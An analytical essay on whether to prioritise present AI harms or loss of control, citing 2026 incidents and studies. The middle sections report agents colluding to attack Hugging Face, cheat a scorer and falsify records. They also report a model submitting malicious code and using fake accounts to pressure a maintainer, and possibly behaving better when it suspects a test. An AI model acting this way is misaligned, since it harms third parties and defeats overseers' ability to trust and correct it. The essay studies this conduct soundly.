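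One objection is that this reasoning could let a person demand any sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The median of 5% in Grace's survey of AI researchers fits this reply, though critics doubt that such estimates mean much.

Price's argument is a convincing reason to take loss of control seriously, but a weaker reason to put it first, because money spent on a large risk achieves little if nobody knows how to reduce it. Price himself wants people to work on both present and long-term risks.

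### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack Cotra wrote about happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat.

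One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified records, although all the falsifications they saw were small.

This is strong evidence for the second premise, because agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. It also supports the first premise, because together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

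The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Some agents sought passwords and shared computing resources, the kinds of things instrumental convergence predicts they would seek. But they sought them to pass a test, and some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the group, which conflicts with a simple picture in which every agent tries to keep itself running.

The harm was also limited. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer assets except solutions to hacking tests. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation has weaknesses, because OpenAI could redact non-public information and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

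### The model that attacked a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in the same month while testing seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations.

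| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

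Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

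With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

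These results also support the second premise. Training can teach a model to answer a question about harm correctly without teaching it to behave well during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept those reasons, which could make misbehaviour harder to detect.

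Such incidents seem to be rare outside unusual tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error made this untrue. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

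Four cases in 9.2 million is about 1 in 2.3 million, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. The two figures don't count quite the same things, but the difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task and its setup.

Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from that explanation, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they disregarded evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's own assessment identified biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems.

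### Why METR thought the risk was still low

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It raised the rating to "low" for July 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR states that it changed none of its conclusions.

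The reason for the low rating matters because capabilities are improving. In a simple model,

risk of catastrophe = chance that a system attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

If the chance of an attempt is 2% and the chance that it succeeds is 0.1%, the risk is 0.002%. If a more capable system would succeed 10% of the time, the risk rises a hundredfold to 0.2%, even though the system is no more likely to try. METR's review is therefore good evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but it also supports early prevention, because the protection it identified will weaken as the first premise continues to hold.

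METR reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research, which could speed up progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Would many AI systems seek power?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but he disputes that the system would therefore seek enough power to disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

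Misalignment alone doesn't close this gap, because a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad argues that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal involves misalignment nearly severe enough to support the argument.

He also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define power roughly as

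power = average, over possible goals, of the best future reward an agent can get from its situation

Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, keeping more options open is the better choice under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Being switched off leaves an agent with a single outcome. Suppose an agent has ten possible outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running. If someone randomly assigned a different reward to each, being switched off would be the best outcome only one time in ten.

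Thorstad objects that this count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. In Thorstad's example, the "off" state is replaced with a dream world that the agent can never leave, where it can choose among 91 harmless activities such as counting sheep. These make up 91 of the 100 outcomes, so by the same reasoning the agent would enter the dream world 91% of the time. If that worked, engineers could easily stop dangerous systems. If it didn't, because a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents will do.

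Training also doesn't assign values at random, which is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Most ways of rearranging a decent person's values would make them prefer robbing an old lady to helping her cross the street, but that doesn't mean they nearly became a robber.

More recent evidence weakens another of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand human goals too well to pursue a badly worded instruction regardless of the harm. But Mythos 5 attacked its target even though it could also give the right answer when AISI asked about that target.

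Defenders of the third premise can also reply that they don't need most AI systems to seek power. Thorstad attacks the claim that "a wide range" of agents would do so to a catastrophic degree, whereas Carlsmith's version requires only that some would. If companies ran ten million agents and one in 100,000 was willing to seize power, there would be 100 such agents. They would still have to overcome people and perhaps the other agents. But copies of one model tend to share its flaws, and the attack on Hugging Face grew as agents recruited each other.

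Thorstad's paper therefore does more to weaken the claim that power-seeking is likely than the claim that it is possible. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents tried to gain lasting control over people. But if one accepts Price's argument, a modest chance that future agents would try to is enough to justify work on preventing it.

### From a failed test to a catastrophe

Some critics doubt that AI will become dangerous soon. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organizations to adapt slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Slower progress would give researchers more time, which would weaken the case for putting loss of control ahead of urgent present harms. But there would still be a case for starting early if the problem takes decades to solve.

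The test conditions also make it hard to draw conclusions about a catastrophe. Safeguards were missing and, in many cases, the tasks were impossible. But AISI points out that Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly in some runs, so impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation. The incidents aren't confined to two organizations either. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Still, attacking a software project is very far from disempowering humanity.

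Ordinary precautions also worked in AISI's case, because a person reviewed the malicious code and rejected it. This fits the argument for making society more resilient. But AISI warns that the precautions sometimes only barely worked and depended on human vigilance. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

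A deeper objection is that the 2026 incidents undermine the case for acting before there is proof. If AI systems fail in small ways first, developers can learn from each failure and correct the next model, as engineers do with aircraft. The incidents did lead to investigations and tighter controls. Cotra replies that this warning might be the last. That is plausible if more capable agents become better at hiding what they do, but nobody can yet show that they will.

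Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in AISI's replays, didn't attack at all, which could mean that Anthropic had fixed the problem. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that researchers might be testing its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. If so, the model might behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

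## Do the two priorities compete, and how could one choose between them?

Work on present harms and work on loss of control compete only where both need the same limited resource, such as money, public attention or lawmakers' time. Warnings about human extinction don't seem to make people care less about present harms. There is much less evidence on whether these warnings draw lawmakers or funders away from present harms.

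### Public attention

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

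Reading headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

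A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, makes the stronger claim that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The experiments support this only weakly. Headlines about existential risk from AI raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms in the first experiment, but in the third, the effect was not significant after correction.

The experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of news coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with ten days for hearings on AI has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

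Concern about present harms might even help reduce later ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest using everyday concerns to build public demand for laws that also reduce severe risks. But the resulting laws may address only the everyday concerns. A limit on teenagers' use of companion chatbots, for example, would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers.

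### Lawmakers' time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the political version of the distraction argument. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

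For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were already powerful, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models.

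This is a good reply to the claim that politicians have abandoned present harms. It is less convincing against the claim that they would have done more about those harms without the debate on existential risk. If a legislature passes 12 bills on present harms this year, up from 10 last year, it could still have passed 15 without that debate. The vetoed California bill took up lawmakers' time without producing a law. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist, but consider the evidence for a serious distraction weak. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

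Enthusiasm about AI may also distract lawmakers from both kinds of risk. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. The committees emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and without specifics. The result may not hold elsewhere. For example, Thorstad points out that the British government called an international summit about existential risk from AI in 2023.

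### Money and researchers

Funders have put large sums into both causes. Griffin's *Humanity AI's First $18M* (2026) reports that ten foundations have committed $500 million over five years to AI in the public interest. They announced the first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund's grantees have fought discrimination and biometric surveillance and worked to make chatbots safer for children.

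On the other side, Thorstad cites a 2024 news report that the Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million. Coefficient Giving, another major funder of AI safety, gave away about $1 billion in 2025, but *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that this total covers all causes and that the amount of Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants is unknown.

These totals can't show whether one cause takes money from the other, because that depends on what donors would have done otherwise. If a donor gives $100 million to research on loss of control, work on present harms loses $10 million if the donor would otherwise have spent 10% of the money there, and $100 million if the donor would have spent all of it there. Competition is probably strongest within one fixed budget, such as a government research programme, and weakest between foundations with different aims.

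Neither side appears to have crowded out the other in published research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted papers at 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. "Ethics" here roughly means present harms such as bias. "Safety" includes loss of control, but also ordinary technical problems such as models that fail in unfamiliar conditions, so the even split probably overstates the work on loss of control. However, the count leaves out papers that appeared only as preprints, which may include much of the AI companies' own safety research.

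The two groups rarely work together. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. An expert on biased hiring software can't easily switch to studying deceptive AI agents, so the groups probably compete mainly for students and other newcomers. Both groups are also small, as the 6,442 papers were about 6% of what the conferences published.

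### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often describe this dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four separate questions: when the effects occur, how advanced the AI has to be, how certain the harm is, and how large it could be. The answer to one question doesn't always predict the answers to the others, as some of the problems in earlier sections illustrate.

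| Problem | When the effects occur | AI required | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in court | Now | Current | Well documented | Usually small |
| Discrimination by hiring software | Now, perhaps lasting for generations | Current | Harm likely, lasting effects uncertain | Large |
| AI agents breaking into other companies' computers | Now | Current | Documented | Limited so far, larger with better agents |
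| Permanent loss of control | Unknown | Much more advanced | Very uncertain | Everyone |

Discrimination by today's software could be a long-term problem if it keeps families poor for generations. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, but it is also evidence about loss of control. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that problems like these, which fall between the two camps, can get too little attention when people choose one camp or the other.

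The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem then.

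Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether work done now can make a future system safer. Evidence like the 2026 incidents can change people's minds about these questions. Other disagreements are about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people not yet born, so two people could agree on every forecast and still choose different priorities.

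### How present problems could lead to later ones

Work on present harms could also reduce the risk of a later catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

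Current AI could act as a risk factor. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may cooperate less, skip safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. AI surveillance gives states more power over their citizens. False information can make it harder for a society to agree that it faces an emergency. If rivalry over AI raised the risk of a catastrophic war from 1% to 1.2%, ending the rivalry would reduce risk by as much as removing a separate 0.2% risk of catastrophe.

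Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these links as a hypothesis and don't estimate how strong they are. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, some of which could reduce the same dangers. Better translation might help diplomats, for instance, and AI can help detect a new disease. Their argument is a reason to examine how present problems could grow, but it doesn't show that fixing any particular one would make a catastrophe less likely.

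Misplaced trust is a second link between the two priorities. People check a system less when it is usually right, but human checks are one of the main defences against AI agents that misbehave. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a person stopped the attack on a software project by reading and rejecting the malicious code.

Suppose a reviewer reads every change an AI agent proposes and catches 90% of the harmful ones. After months of good work from the agent, the reviewer reads only one change in five. The share of harmful changes that get through rises from 10% to 82% (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), although the agent is no more likely to misbehave. The experiments on over-reliance make this scenario plausible, but they tested ordinary mistakes, not an AI system trying to get past its overseers.

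This link can also put the two priorities in conflict. Making an agent more accurate reduces present harm, but gives its overseers less reason to stay alert and fewer mistakes to practise catching. If the agent's rare failures are deliberate attacks, greater accuracy on ordinary work could leave people worse protected against them. Some researchers suggest planting known errors in the overseers' work to measure over-reliance, which could also keep the overseers in practice.

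Some critics argue that a catastrophe would require human failings such as recklessness or overconfidence. They conclude that if people dealt with those failings, which they already have good reasons to do, there would be little need for separate work on superintelligent AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. And even careful people may be unable to monitor a system far more capable than they are.

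### Where extra effort would help most

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. A better way to compare projects is

expected benefit = severity of the harm × how far the extra effort lowers its probability

Dividing the total benefit by the cost shows how much good each dollar does. How neglected a problem is matters because the first few researchers to work on it usually achieve more than the next few. It also matters who is acting, since one organization can achieve a lot with the same money or time that would achieve nothing at another.

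Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 than competitive dynamics (unsafe races between companies or countries). But they estimated that cost-effective mitigation would lower both probabilities by about the same amount, 10 percentage points. Their estimates were 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misalignment and 7 for power centralization. Power centralization ranks third of these five risks by likelihood but last by how much mitigation would reduce it.

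The study has no figures for neglectedness or cost, so the last three rows of this table are invented to show how these two factors could change the order.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 21.5% | 16.6% | Dangerous capabilities |
| Drop with mitigation | 10 points | 10 points | Equal |
| Part of the drop that nobody is working on yet | 2 points | 10 points | Competitive dynamics |
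| Cost of achieving that part | $1 billion | $20 billion | |
| Drop per extra $1 billion | 2 points | 0.5 points | Dangerous capabilities |

In this example, dangerous capabilities are much less neglected, but each extra dollar still does more good there. If the cost for competitive dynamics were $2 billion instead of $20 billion, the answer would be the opposite. The experts' probabilities alone can't settle the question, because they are compatible with either result.

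A large drop also doesn't always mean that a risk needs more money. Saeri and colleagues note that efforts to reduce some of these risks may already be under way. That could be a reason to spend less on them.

The risks also overlap. An agreement that slowed a race between companies could give them time to test models for dangerous capabilities, so it might reduce both risks. Adding the two reductions together would count some prevented catastrophes twice. Estimating what a particular measure would achieve is safer than choosing a category of risk and funding everything in it.

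### Extra weight for present victims or future generations

The study puts a disaster that kills just over a million people in the same category as human extinction. Someone who cares about future generations will treat these very differently, because people can rebuild only after the first. Giving more weight to the future therefore strengthens the case for preventing permanent outcomes, such as extinction or a dictatorship that nobody can remove, more than the case for preventing disasters from which society would recover.

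Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first makes medical AI safer and is almost certain to save 100 lives. The second lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100 million, which saves 80 lives on average in a world of 8 billion people.

| How the funder counts lives | Medical AI project | Extinction project |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today counts equally | 100 | 80 |
| The patients count double because they are in need now | 200 | 80 |
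| Future people also count equally, and there would be ten times as many as today | 100 | 880 |
| The same, but the second project lowers the risk by only 1 in a billion | 100 | 88 |

The choice depends on values in the first three rows, but in the last it depends on how well the extinction project works, which nobody can measure well. A funder who cares deeply about future generations should still choose the medical project if the extinction project achieves only a tenth of what its supporters hope. Someone who gives present patients double weight should choose the extinction project if it works three times as well as expected, since it would then save 240 lives on average, compared with a weighted total of 200 for the medical project. People who argue only about values can therefore miss the more useful question of whether a project works.

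Some people care about the future but still give extra weight to present victims, because they think that society should help the worst off first, or that it owes more to people whom existing companies and governments are already harming. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a related objection, that wealthy people in the global North tend to decide whose survival counts as the most important risk. Misinformation in Kenya may get less attention than it would if funders lived there. But a catastrophe would affect poorer countries too, so the objection is a reason to give them more say in the decision rather than to assume what they would choose.

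### What a user, a voter, a regulator and a developer can change

The experts in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments. Other people can still act, and the best priority for each depends on what they can change.

Users have almost no influence over a race between AI companies, but they have a lot over how much they rely on AI. They can check the answers that their health or money depends on and limit what an AI agent may do without approval. They can sensibly put over-reliance first, even though the experts ranked it only 20th by severity.

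A voter has slightly more influence over the larger risks but usually chooses between whole parties or candidates. Voters can support both a law against AI fraud and safety tests for powerful models, so they have less need to rank the two than someone with a fixed budget. They do need to check what a proposal covers, because it may mention both dangers but address only one.

A regulator has to divide its staff between the two priorities, but unlike a company, it can set rules for every developer. Under such a rule, a careful developer no longer falls behind its competitors, so competitive dynamics are a better target for regulators than for individual companies. The rule may still fail if developers in other countries ignore it. MIT's summary of the study therefore recommends international coordination on such risks.

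Regulators also need technical experts. According to Founders Pledge, which funds projects in this area, regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks and compare the results. Hiring more staff could be a better use of money than passing another law if inspectors can't enforce existing laws. The same experts could also investigate present harms, at least when the problem is in the model.

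Developers can change a model before anyone uses it, so they are best placed to deal with dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that safeguards at this stage, such as protecting a model from theft or filtering harmful requests, can reduce several risks at once. Customers can check a model's answers, but they can't retrain it or search its internal records for signs of deception. So if a developer has one free team of engineers, work that nobody outside the company could do may deserve priority, unless the product is already hurting people in ways only the developer can fix.
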